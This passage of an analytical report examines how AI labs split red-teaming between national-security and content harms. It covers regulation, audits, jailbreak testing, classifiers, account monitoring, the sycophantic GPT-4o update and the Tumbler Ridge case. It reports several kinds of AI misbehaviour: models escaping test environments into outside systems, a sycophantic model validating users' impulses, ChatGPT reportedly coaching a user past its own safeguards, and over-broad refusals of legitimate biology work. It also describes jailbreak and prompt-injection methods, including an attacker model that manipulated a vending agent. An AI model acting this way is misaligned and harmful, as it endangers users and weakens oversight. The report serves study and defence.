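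The content laws mostly concern the service users receive. The companion-chatbot law, which California's governor signed in October 2025, requires a company to have a protocol to stop its chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and to refer at-risk users to crisis services. An injured user can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, whereas only the attorney general can seek penalties under the frontier AI act. So a lab has good legal reasons to test for both sorts of harm, but the frontier team's results go into documents for governments, while a content team's failures may lead a customer to sue the company.

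States are still adding to the content-harm side. Duball describes state legislatures as concentrating on chatbots and automated decisions while Congress remains deadlocked (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). A biased model used for automated decisions can lose someone a job or a loan.

### The FTC and the Hugging Face lawsuits

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, does not follow the division. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer-protection law. The agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety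 incidents* (2026). Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

The FTC's power over unfair and deceptive practices doesn't depend on the type of harm. If a company tells customers that it tests its models safely and then lets them escape onto the internet, the FTC could in principle treat that much as it would a false claim about parental controls. A subpoena doesn't show that the FTC will do so, since it is a demand for evidence and not an accusation.

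California went further on 16 November 2026 and sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026), the state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. A private class action was already under way. Duball reports that the plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of violating California's computer-fraud law and argue that the agents' autonomy is no defence.

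Foreseeability may depend on what OpenAI's staff had said. Duball also relays a New York Times report, based on company emails, that staff had raised concerns about the security of OpenAI's models months before the break-in. According to the report, executives had called for faster testing, which went ahead without adequate security checks. None of this has gone to trial yet. The victim of a badly contained cyber test is an ordinary company with the usual grounds to complain, and if the state wins, labs will face liability for how they run dangerous-capability tests, whatever the model scores.

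### What the accord's auditors will examine

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). The accord has four layers. Companies set up internal controls, an internal team checks that the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator independently checks the same thing, and a board committee receives the reports.

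What the auditors examine therefore depends on the first layer. *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026) quotes the text, which says the controls are to monitor models' capabilities and alignment "around areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats", and to ensure that models don't hack into systems or access them in unintended ways. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) connects the wording on hacking to recent testing incidents at three of the signatories, including four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems from a test environment.

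The quoted commitments do not mention bias, child safety or self-harm. A company could include them under the words "areas like", but nothing requires it to. The red-teaming pledge that the White House obtained in July 2023 had included societal risks as well.

The audit's scope is also narrow within national security. Auditors are to assess whether the controls "are operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended, so a weak monitor that works as designed could pass. Such an audit might still have caught the gap between what OpenAI believed about its isolated agents and what they were doing, because that control did not work as intended.

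The accord sets no qualifications for auditors and no test of independence, as Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO*. A firm could help design a company's controls and then assess them, or it could agree to a very narrow scope, and customers could mistake a favourable report for a general endorsement. The objection is valid, although Desai runs a company that sells such audits and would benefit from stricter entry rules.

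In early December the six companies agreed to have an internal safety team, an auditor and a roadmap for technical controls by 31 December, and minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026). They also aim to hold the first meeting of the board committee by the January date. They set no deadline for an auditor to finish any work. The News International's *Trump administration's latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) adds that the companies must draft roadmaps for cybersecurity and biosecurity, which again leaves out content harms. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it sets out no consequences for a company that ignores it, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026).

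Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, reported that the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the FTC, a consumer protection agency, would lead the administration's AI task force. So far the security side has set the agenda. At its first official meeting, the task force commissioned a report on AI risk in three areas, which Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, lists as cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and model control and accountability. Of these topics, only accountability might include consumer harm.

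### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, think the national-security framing has weakened safety standards even for the dangers it is supposed to address. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), their paper, starts from the work of Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the atomic bomb and later developed methods of risk analysis for nuclear power. In Starr's scheme, experts estimate how large a risk is, and society, through elected representatives and regulators, decides how much of it to accept. No such decision exists for AI. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that labs have instead set their own limits, justifying them with an arms race with China and speculative catastrophes.

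Khlaaf and Myers West call the result "safety revisionism". In ordinary engineering, a safety case is an argument that a particular system, in a particular setting, meets an existing limit. AI labs use the term for documents that help set the limit, or that support claims, such as that a model won't cause "large-scale catastrophe", without specifying how large or how likely. Khlaaf and Myers West object to "red-teaming" on similar grounds, because probing a general model for bad outputs can't establish that it is safe for a specific job, such as helping to select military targets.

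Under one standard engineering scheme, a safety function at the strictest of four levels may fail at most once in 10,000 times it is needed. To show that with 95% confidence, a lab would need about 30,000 independent trials without a failure. GPT-6 Astra failed to refuse 8.5% of requests on OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, which would put the model by itself in the loosest level. This comparison is harsh on OpenAI, because the prompts were deliberately difficult and it has further safeguards around the model. But attackers also choose difficult prompts, and OpenAI has published no target failure rate for the whole system.

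Khlaaf and Myers West write mainly about military AI and say little about toxic or biased output, but part of their argument applies to it. Starr distinguished societal risk, the chance of one event that kills many people, from individual risk, the chance that any one person dies. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that democracies weigh both, while autocracies and armies favour societal risk. The labs' frameworks count almost nothing but societal risk, so a chatbot that harms users one at a time will probably never reach their thresholds. On this view, bias and self-harm lost priority because labs and governments chose, without asking the public, to count risk this way.

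The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* says that working with the defence ministry's scientists pushes Britain's institute towards military use of models that have their own security flaws. An institute that helps the government adopt a technology may find it harder to report that the technology isn't ready.

Defenders of the security focus can answer that only the state can do some of this work, because only the state holds the nuclear secrets, can clear people to see them and has the duty to protect the country if a test is wrong. Birtwistle, one of the sharpest critics of the British change, accepted in UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* that addressing national-security risks is "an essential duty of any government". Events have also weakened one premise of the 2025 critique by Khlaaf and Myers West, which treated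 dangerous autonomous capabilities as speculative. Models have since broken into a hardened test network without help and into a real company without permission.

This reply better justifies what governments added to national-security testing than what they took away from other testing. A government can check a nuclear classifier and also study discrimination, which it already has laws against. Governments also haven't used their special knowledge to settle Starr's question. California's law defines a catastrophe by deaths and dollars of damage, but it lets each developer decide what probability of one is acceptable.

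## Attacks and safeguards that both kinds of testing share

A lab can assign testing for weapons and hate speech to different people, but both groups test the same model, and safety training teaches it to refuse requests on both subjects. A jailbreak that defeats refusals on one subject may therefore work on another, so a content tester may find a way to get help with a weapon. OpenAI calls a jailbreak universal if it works on many prohibited requests without the attacker redesigning it for each one, and thinks some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this type.

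Jailbreaks don't always transfer, though. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about testing at Britain's AI Security Institute, reported that unlocking biological misuse took about five hours in a model that produced other harmful content after about ten minutes. The developer had probably put extra safeguards around biology that the quicker jailbreak, aimed at the model's refusals, did not defeat. Transfer is probably easier in the other direction, since an attack that works on biology is likely to work on less protected subjects too.

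Because a weapons project takes many questions, Davies and colleagues look for jailbreaks that keep working, not for a single toxic reply.

### What a model can do, and what gets past its safeguards

Capability tests measure what a model could do for someone without safeguards, and safeguard tests measure how much of that an attacker can get despite them. Refusals can make the two measurements hard to separate, as they did in Anthropic's biology tests.

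OpenAI had the same problem with a 60-question test of the practical know-how involved in making a biological threat. GPT-6 Astra got 38 questions right, or 63%, well below the experts' 80%. But it had refused 16 others or answered them only in part. When OpenAI counted those 16 as correct, the score rose to 90%. If Astra had instead done as well on them as on the 44 it did answer, it would have scored about 86%, still above the experts. The raw score alone would therefore mislead readers about what the model knows.

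Outside evaluators can't always make this correction. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Anthropic's Fable 5 because it refused some of their prompts and a weaker model answered others. Their scores measured the product with its safeguards, which most customers use, but not the underlying model.

Safeguard tests have the opposite problem, because a jailbroken model's answer may be wrong or too hard for a novice to use. The AI Security Institute (UK AISI) warns that a model's compliance with harmful requests may therefore not indicate risk. For this reason, OpenAI checks how much of its ability a model loses while jailbroken. Four private red-teaming firms found no jailbreak of Astra that met OpenAI's severity criteria. OpenAI's own testers, who could read the model's private reasoning and the internal safeguard policies,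 found new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits, and OpenAI added protections against them.

### GPT-Red

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a model trained to attack the company's other models. Like a human red-teamer, GPT-Red sends a prompt, looks at the response and tries again. During training, it earned a reward whenever it made one of several defending models fail, and the defenders earned rewards for resisting and finishing their original tasks. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find new attacks. OpenAI used about as much computing power for this training as for some of its largest post-training runs, which refine a model after it has learned from text.

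OpenAI trained GPT-Red mainly on prompt injection. In a replica of a published contest, it succeeded against the older GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. It also attacked a live AI agent running a vending machine in OpenAI's office, and got it to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents and cancel another customer's order. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The resulting GPT-5.6 Sol failed against 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red in-house because a model this good at attacking other models would be useful to criminals.

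OpenAI had GPT-Red and other attacking models write jailbreak prompts on biology, violence and cybersecurity to test Astra. The table shows the share of prompts each model refused without classifiers. GPT-6 Luna is a small, cheap model from the same family as Astra.

| Subject | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 97.3% | 73.8% |
| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 98.2% | 73.0% |
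| Violence, moderate | 21.6% | 94.7% | 77.0% |
| Violence, severe | 48.3% | 98.3% | 89.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 59.0% | 91.5% | 87.5% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores partly reflect prompts built to beat earlier models. Astra's improvement on every subject is consistent with jailbreak resistance transferring from one subject to another. But OpenAI also trained Astra directly against biology and cyber jailbreaks, so the table doesn't show whether transfer caused the improvement. Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in training, which tests the model against unfamiliar attacks but not on unfamiliar subjects. To test transfer, a lab would have to leave one subject out of the training and then measure refusals on it. OpenAI notes that Luna may score as it does because it refuses more requests of every kind, including legitimate ones.

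Even Astra let through 2.7% of the high-risk biology prompts. If attempts were independent, someone who tried 25 of them would have about an even chance of at least one success, since $1-0.973^{25} \approx 0.50$. OpenAI, like Anthropic, worries less about a single success in biology than about repeated help.

### Classifiers outside the model

An attacker who talks a model out of refusing has not necessarily got past the classifiers around it. According to SecurityWeek, after a researcher shared apparently dangerous output from Fable 5, Anthropic replied in June 2026 that its strongest protections run separately from the model. The company also found that some of the output had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general, public information.

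A second layer of safeguards adds less protection when the same attacks defeat both layers. Astra's refusals miss 2.7% of biology attacks. If a classifier missed 5% of those, about 0.14% of all the attacks would succeed. If the classifier missed all of them, 2.7% would succeed. OpenAI trains the model's biology refusals separately from its classifiers for this reason.

Anthropic calls its main defence of this kind Constitutional Classifiers. It develops their training data using a "constitution", a set of rules about what to block and what to allow. In February 2025 it invited the public to break them. For a week, participants tried to get a demonstration version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer eight levels of questions about CBRN weapons. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports 339 participants and more than 300,000 chat interactions, an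 average of nearly 900 each.

Four teams passed all eight levels and earned $55,000 between them. One used a universal jailbreak, another used a nearly universal one, and the other two needed several different jailbreaks. So a jailbreak that worked on one question didn't always work on another, even within a single subject. The challenge showed that determined outsiders could beat the classifiers. It also suggested that few could do so in a week, though many of the 339 participants may not have tried hard.

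The British and American institutes had much better access. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes their tests of several versions of the classifiers on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic gave them internal documents on the safeguards, the classifiers' scores as they worked, and models ranging from unprotected to fully protected. The testers found a way to bypass detection entirely, which Anthropic patched. They also found a universal jailbreak. If Anthropic had blocked only that attack, similar attacks would still have worked, so it restructured its safeguards. Later the testers built an automated system that turned a weaker jailbreak into an effective universal one.

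An ordinary attacker has none of this access and would probably need more time. These findings also come from Anthropic's account of tests on its own product. But they are detailed and unflattering, and the redesign is good evidence that the institutes found something the company had missed.

Classifiers and other safeguards have made models harder to jailbreak, at least on some subjects. UK AISI compared two leading systems released six months apart and found that a universal jailbreak for biological misuse took about 40 times as much expert effort on one as on the other, though its testers succeeded on both. Davies said the time needed had risen from ten minutes to seven hours, and reported that the institute had broken every system it tested. Capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in models' resistance to jailbreaks ($R^2 = 0.097$). A lab therefore can't rely on greater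 capability to make a model harder to jailbreak, and the strongest protection will be on the subjects that get the most safeguard work.

### Sending requests to a weaker model

When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it expected its classifiers to flag some harmless requests, so it had Opus 4.8, a less capable model, answer the flagged requests. Anthropic reported that this fallback occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Because users get an answer instead of a refusal after a false alarm, the company can use a stricter classifier.

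Anthropic also sets the classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, and calls this a safety margin. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that many jailbreaks get responses only to requests within this margin. The company includes among these a jailbreak found by Amazon's researchers, who got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that less capable models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration.

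The US government took the finding much more seriously. On 12 June, three days after the launch, it imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding. According to Anthropic, researchers at CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

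To make such disputes easier to settle, Anthropic drafted a severity scale for cyber jailbreaks, from 0 to 4. A jailbreak scores higher if it gives attackers abilities they lack, works on many tasks, takes little effort to use and is easy to find. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools scores 0 regardless of the other criteria. Getting a model to find Log4Shell, a notorious software flaw, would have been serious in December 2021 but would score 0 today, because every scanner detects it. Most jailbreaks for hate speech would also score 0 on a scale like this, even if the output did a lot of harm.

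Anthropic was even stricter about biology. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked, because waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed access for everyone by weeks or months. People who asked about symptoms or laboratory results got the weaker model. In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. Flagged biology requests now go to Opus 5, while those about offensive hacking still go to Opus 4.8. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remain blocked on Fable, so professional biologists still can't use it for much of their work.

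### Monitoring accounts

The last layer acts on users rather than single requests. If a user repeatedly seeks help with biological or cyber misuse, OpenAI may review the account, make the model refuse more of the user's requests, cut off access to its most advanced abilities or ban the user. Anthropic's Safeguards team does similar work for a wider range of harms. It warns or bans users, blocks fraudulent new accounts and monitors places such as hacker forums and social media to study serious misuse. The team also compares uploaded images with databases of known child sexual abuse material, and it helped build the nuclear classifier.

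Account monitoring can be used against both kinds of harm, but it often catches misuse late. A ban may still interrupt a weapons project that requires months of questions, though it does much less for the victim of a scam that the model has already helped to write.

### Why some subjects have more layers

OpenAI uses its two-stage misuse monitor for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The monitor can block a reply before the user sees it. For other subjects, OpenAI relies more on refusals and later enforcement, although it also combines warning signs from several conversations to help the model respond to self-harm and violence. Anthropic has classifiers for many harms, but for most of them it adjusts the model's instructions or acts against the account. It stops the model from responding only in a narrow set of cases. Its cyber classifiers don't cover fraud and scams unless they involve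 malware or other hacking.

The usual defence of this arrangement is that a successful biological attack could kill thousands of people, so it makes sense to put the strongest protection there first. But severity doesn't explain every choice. Fable's classifiers also block distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a competing one. Anthropic reasonably argues that distillation could spread dangerous abilities without safeguards, but the company also has a commercial interest in preventing it.

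False blocks are a better reason not to put the same classifiers on everything. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested both of OpenAI's models with their safeguards on. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from GPT-5.6 Sol's 66.2%, but it allowed only 95.3% of the harmless ones, down from 99%. If 10 of every 10,000 biology requests were harmful, Astra would, at these rates, stop one or two more of them than Sol and turn away about 370 more harmless ones. The real increase in false blocks is probably smaller, since everyday questions are likely to be easier to recognise as harmless than those in a safeguard test.

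That may be acceptable for preventing a biological attack. For self-harm, the same approach could do damage, because many of the people it cut off would be asking for help. Anthropic works with ThroughLine, a crisis-support organisation, on how Claude should respond in such conversations, so that it doesn't simply refuse. Blocking makes more sense for fraud, though a fraud classifier would also have to let through people asking whether a message is a scam.

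Monitoring also takes computing power, which matters mostly for common subjects. OpenAI limits the computation by running a fast classifier on every conversation and passing only the relevant ones to a slower model that reasons about them. Suppose the classifier adds 1% to the computation for each conversation, and the slower model adds 50% for each one it reviews. If 2% of conversations involve biology or hacking, the two together add about 2% overall. Covering subjects that come up in another 20% of conversations would raise that to about 12%. A lab could therefore extend this monitoring to rare and serious harms, such as child sexual exploitation, much more easily than to everything in its usage policy.

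## Harms that neither kind of testing covered well

Weapons and hacking get the strongest safeguards, and most of what a usage policy forbids gets a routine test. Some harms fit neither arrangement well, including persuasion, chatbots that flatter their users or make them dependent, violence on the scale of a school shooting, and sexualised pictures of real people.

The division of red-teaming may explain why a lab missed a harm, but only if no team had the job of testing for it. If a team had that job and made a bad decision, the miss doesn't count against the division.

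Other explanations are possible, and each would leave different evidence. If a company was in a hurry, it would have skipped tests or overruled its testers. If the policy was weak, the model would have broken no rule. If measurement was poor, the company would have run the tests and the results would have looked fine. If the harm builds up over months of use, each reply might look acceptable on its own.

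### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion was one of the four subjects that OpenAI gave its Preparedness team from the start, in October 2023. The team's contest for overlooked risks suggests that the subject was awkward. Most entrants wrote about persuasion, but only one of the nine winning entries that OpenAI listed came close to it, and that entry was about finding targets for blackmail and scams. OpenAI graded entries partly on uniqueness, so an entry about a fear that most entrants shared was unlikely to win.

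In 2024 OpenAI tested GPT-4o for political persuasion by comparing its articles and chatbot conversations with articles by professional writers. The model was no more persuasive overall, but it beat the professionals in 3 of 12 comparisons. OpenAI rated it "medium" for persuasion and "low" in the other three risk categories. Persuasion was therefore the category in which GPT-4o came closest to a rating that would have blocked its release.

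In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework because it did not fit the new definition of severe harm, which had to be measurable. A manipulated election might do enormous damage, but nobody can count that damage in deaths or dollars. OpenAI still addressed persuasion through its rules on model behaviour, its restrictions on political campaigning and its investigations of influence operations, but it no longer had a persuasion threshold that could hold up a model's release.

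Regulators and competitors, by contrast, were adding manipulation to their lists of risks. The EU's code of practice named harmful manipulation as a systemic risk in July 2025, and Google added a capability level for it in September. xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, followed in June 2026. Its framework (xAI, 2026) lists manipulation as one of four main risks, in wording taken from the EU code. The framework explains how xAI addresses the other three, which are CBRN weapons, loss of control and hacking, but it has no such passage on manipulation and describes no test for it.

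Anthropic tests for influence operations in two ways. One test uses a helpful-only version of the model and sorts its abilities into two tiers:

- At Tier 1, the model can automate more than half of the technical groundwork for a campaign that would normally need several sophisticated groups.
- At Tier 2, it can run a deceptive campaign from start to finish with less than 10% human oversight. It must also be able to build relationships, exploit people's trust and change their beliefs over a long period without their noticing.

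Mythos 5.1 could handle the operational side, but Anthropic had not established how well the model worked on real people, so it decided that the model had not conclusively passed Tier 2. Anthropic treats doubt more strictly for its CB-1 weapons threshold, where it assumes the worst.

The missing evidence is hard to get because a full test of Tier 2 would mean manipulating people for weeks without their knowledge, which no ethics committee should approve. A lab could instead ask volunteers to consent to some unspecified persuasion, try to change their minds about something trivial, and tell them afterwards. This test would still be a proxy, as is every biology test that stops short of producing a pathogen.

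Anthropic's other test measures how often the model goes along with a simulated propagandist. Fable 5.1 behaved appropriately in 65% of these conversations, down from 79% for Fable 5. The difference is about 22 of 160 conversations, and two or three of the 16 scenarios could explain all of it. Still, a model that may be near Tier 2 also seems to refuse less often. Anthropic reports the two results in different parts of the system card, and no published threshold combines them.

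The division is more to blame for the neglect of persuasion than for that of the other three harms. Persuasion is a dangerous capability when a propagandist uses it on a whole country and a content problem when a chatbot writes one misleading post, so national-security and content-harm testers each have a reason to leave it to the other. Poor measurement made the neglect worse, because under OpenAI's criteria the difficulty of counting the harm became a reason to drop it. But it is hard to trace any particular injury to the missing threshold, so its absence is a gap in testing more than a proven failure.

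### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In the same month that OpenAI dropped persuasion, it released an update to GPT-4o that made the model too sycophantic, meaning too inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update flattered people, but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update reached all users on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI saw that something was wrong, and it changed the system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

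OpenAI scores each answer with several reward signals during reinforcement learning. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A simple version of the arithmetic shows how changes that look harmless separately can do this. Let $w$ be the share of the total reward that comes from signals of what users like:

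$$R = (1-w)\,r_{\text{main}} + w\,r_{\text{user}}$$

Suppose a candid answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.3 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user ratings have weight $w$ and the main signal has the rest, the candid answer scores higher overall as long as $w$ is below 0.25. If two changes each raise $w$ from zero to 0.15, a tester who tries either one alone will see no problem. Together they raise it to 0.30, and training favours the flattering answer.

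None of the stages in OpenAI's pre-launch review was well suited to catching sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch focused mostly on direct harm by a malicious user. OpenAI tested for dangerous capabilities only in models that might be at the frontier, and it red-teamed only those models and risky new products. A personality update to an existing model was probably neither. OpenAI tested the model's answers about suicide and health, but it had no launch test for sycophancy and had not made its research on emotional reliance part of the launch process.

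Some experts who tried the model by hand thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway, because the automated scores were good and users in a small trial liked it. The company later called this the wrong decision.

Poor measurement best explains why OpenAI missed the sycophancy. The company judged the update partly by whether users liked it, and people tend to like flattery. It also gave users' approval more weight than its experts' unease, which is a natural mistake for a company with a popular product. Haste is a less likely explanation, since OpenAI seems to have run its usual tests. Weak policy doesn't explain the miss, because OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour already discouraged sycophancy.

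A small trial could also easily have missed serious harm. Suppose the update would have pushed one user in 10,000 into a crisis each week. A one-week trial of 5,000 people would have had a 61% chance of including no such case. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so at that rate the update would have pushed about 50,000 people into a crisis each week.

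The division of red-teaming had little to do with why testers missed the problem with GPT-4o. Both kinds of red-teamers mostly imagine someone trying to make the model misbehave, whether to build a weapon or to get a slur. GPT-4o's users asked ordinary questions rather than attacking the model, and they were themselves the people at risk. A single team that imagined the same attacker would probably have missed the problem too.

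OpenAI promised to treat faults in a model's behaviour, including its personality, as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy and let some users try models early.

### Dependence, self-harm and teenagers

The update was available to everyone for only a few days, so it can't explain the wider complaints about chatbots and mental health. The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026) describes a stream of lawsuits since 2024 against OpenAI and other chatbot makers. Some plaintiffs say heavy use harmed them or their children. Others say chatbots fed delusions and despair, and led people to suicide or murder-suicide.

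Cause is hard to establish in such cases, because people in distress may be more likely to talk to a chatbot for hours. But OpenAI accepted part of the criticism in August 2025, when it acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation gets longer. This is a serious problem for anyone relying on single-prompt tests, which would measure the safeguards when they work best.

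In October 2025 OpenAI added emotional reliance, and mental-health emergencies other than suicide, to the standard tests it runs on new models. Until then, OpenAI had studied emotional reliance but had no launch test for it, so this harm came close to being no one's responsibility. Self-harm had been in the standard tests for years, and someone was already responsible for suicide risk, so the lawsuits over suicides raise the different question of whether OpenAI did that work well enough.

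By September 2026 the tests were much more detailed. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra not to encourage exclusive or dependent relationships with users of any age. The model should also refuse romantic roleplay with users under 18 and avoid presenting itself to them as a substitute for real relationships. When a teenager seems to need help, it should point them towards parents, teachers or counsellors. Separately from the model, OpenAI suggests breaks during long sessions and gives parents some controls.

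Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories of the teen-safety test. The largest gains were on eating disorders and on age-restricted goods and dangerous challenges. The other four categories were emotional reliance, self-harm, sexual content and gore. OpenAI ran the test with the protections for teenagers switched on, so the results apply only to teenagers the system identifies as such. A 15-year-old misclassified as an adult gets the adult limits, and the test doesn't measure how often that happens.

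OpenAI also tests conversations about self-harm and violence in which no single message reveals the danger. The model has to recognize it from the whole exchange and calm the situation. Astra made significant gains on these tests, which OpenAI also ran with a safeguard that passes on warning signs from earlier conversations. The tests improve on asking one harmful question at a time. But dependence can develop over months, and a model could pass every one of these tests while a user slowly stops seeing friends.

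To learn about that, a lab has to study how people use the product. Anthropic groups real conversations into broad topics with a method meant to protect privacy, and has used it to study the emotional effects of using Claude. A lab could go further and follow volunteers for several months, comparing heavy users with people randomly assigned to use the chatbot less. Such a study would take longer than the gap between many recent model releases, so a lab could use the results to help set rules for future models, but rarely to decide whether to release the current one.

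Anthropic's Safeguards team works on self-harm and child safety as well as weapons misuse, but this joint ownership has not eliminated the problem. In September Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 sometimes validated self-harm as a way of coping by acknowledging that it can relieve difficult emotions, and mildly reinforced users' bad experiences of crisis services. These remarks appeared in replies that discouraged self-harm and directed the user to human help, so a test that checked only whether the model encouraged self-harm would have passed them.

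### The Tumbler Ridge attack

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old, Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed her mother and stepbrother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She then killed five children and a teacher at the local secondary school before killing herself. At least 25 other people were injured.

The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026) reported that the suspect described scenarios of gun violence to ChatGPT over several days in June 2025, eight months before the shooting. An automated system flagged the posts, and about a dozen OpenAI employees debated what to do. Some thought the posts pointed to real violence and urged the company's leaders to tell the Canadian police. The leaders decided against it, and OpenAI banned her account.

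Two weeks after the attack, OpenAI's vice president of global policy wrote to Canada's AI minister that reviewers had not found the "credible and imminent planning" the company then required before it would contact the police (O'Leary, 2026). She also disclosed that the attacker had opened a second account. OpenAI had a system for spotting banned users who came back, but the company found this account only after the attacker's name became public.

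The automated detection worked, and people read what it found. The failures came afterwards, in the rule for calling the police and in the search for returning users. Both were outside the model, so red-teaming before launch would not have changed them.

The rule had a reasonable purpose. If 1,000 accounts a year reached this stage of review and one belonged to a future attacker, reporting them all would send the police to 999 people who were writing fiction, venting or unwell. OpenAI says it weighs the distress this can cause. But a rule that requires evidence of an imminent plan will miss people who never type a target and a date. OpenAI had loosened its criteria for this reason some months before the letter, with advice from mental health and law enforcement experts. O'Leary wrote that the company would have reported the account under the new criteria. Either OpenAI did not apply them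 to accounts it had already banned, or it did and overlooked this one.

A report might not have prevented the attack, though British Columbia argues in its lawsuit that one telephone call could have (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). The local police already knew the attacker. They had visited her home several times over mental-health concerns and had temporarily removed guns from it. Another warning might have made no difference, but it seems more likely that the posts would have meant more to officers who knew this history than they did to OpenAI, which didn't.

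Who made the decision is in dispute. Survivors claim in lawsuits that company leaders vetoed a recommendation from the safety team, and that the decision belonged to Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane had been involved, according to The Straits Times. No court has tested the claim, but if the plaintiffs are right, OpenAI let concern for its reputation influence a safety decision.

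The model itself may also have failed. Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret* relays a Mother Jones report that ChatGPT advised the attacker on how to get around its own safeguards and obtain information about violent scenarios. Violence is a standard subject for content tests, so if the report is accurate, those tests missed something basic.

In November, McIntyre (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* that OpenAI wanted the records of the conversations to stay sealed and claimed the same free-speech protection for conversations with AI that books and video games have. In early December, a California judge ordered the release of the conversations, according to CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

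The division may have had an indirect effect. Eight deaths are far below the thousands that OpenAI's framework counts as severe harm, and below the 50 in California's law. Violence on this scale therefore falls outside the rules that force a decision about releasing a model, and it gets fewer automatic safeguards than biology does. But this account had already reached human reviewers and then the company's leaders. OpenAI handled the case badly even though a team was responsible for the problem and understood it well enough to argue about it. The team either lost the argument or applied a rule that was too narrow.

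Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised in April. DW reported that the province's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient". OpenAI has promised direct contacts with the Canadian police, better detection of returning users and periodic reviews of its automated thresholds. It could also red-team its own reviewers by adding disguised versions of past cases to their queue and counting how many they report. Such a test would be closer to the actual failure than another test of the model, but the letter does not mention one.

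### Sexualised images made with Grok

Elon Musk's company xAI makes Grok, which answers requests in public on X, his social network. In late December 2025, users began asking Grok to edit photographs of real women and children to remove their clothes or show them in bikinis and sexual poses, and it produced these images on an enormous scale.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 29 December 2025 | The image feature launches on X |
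| 30 December | xAI updates its frontier-safety framework |
| 9 January 2026 | X limits image generation through Grok to paying users |
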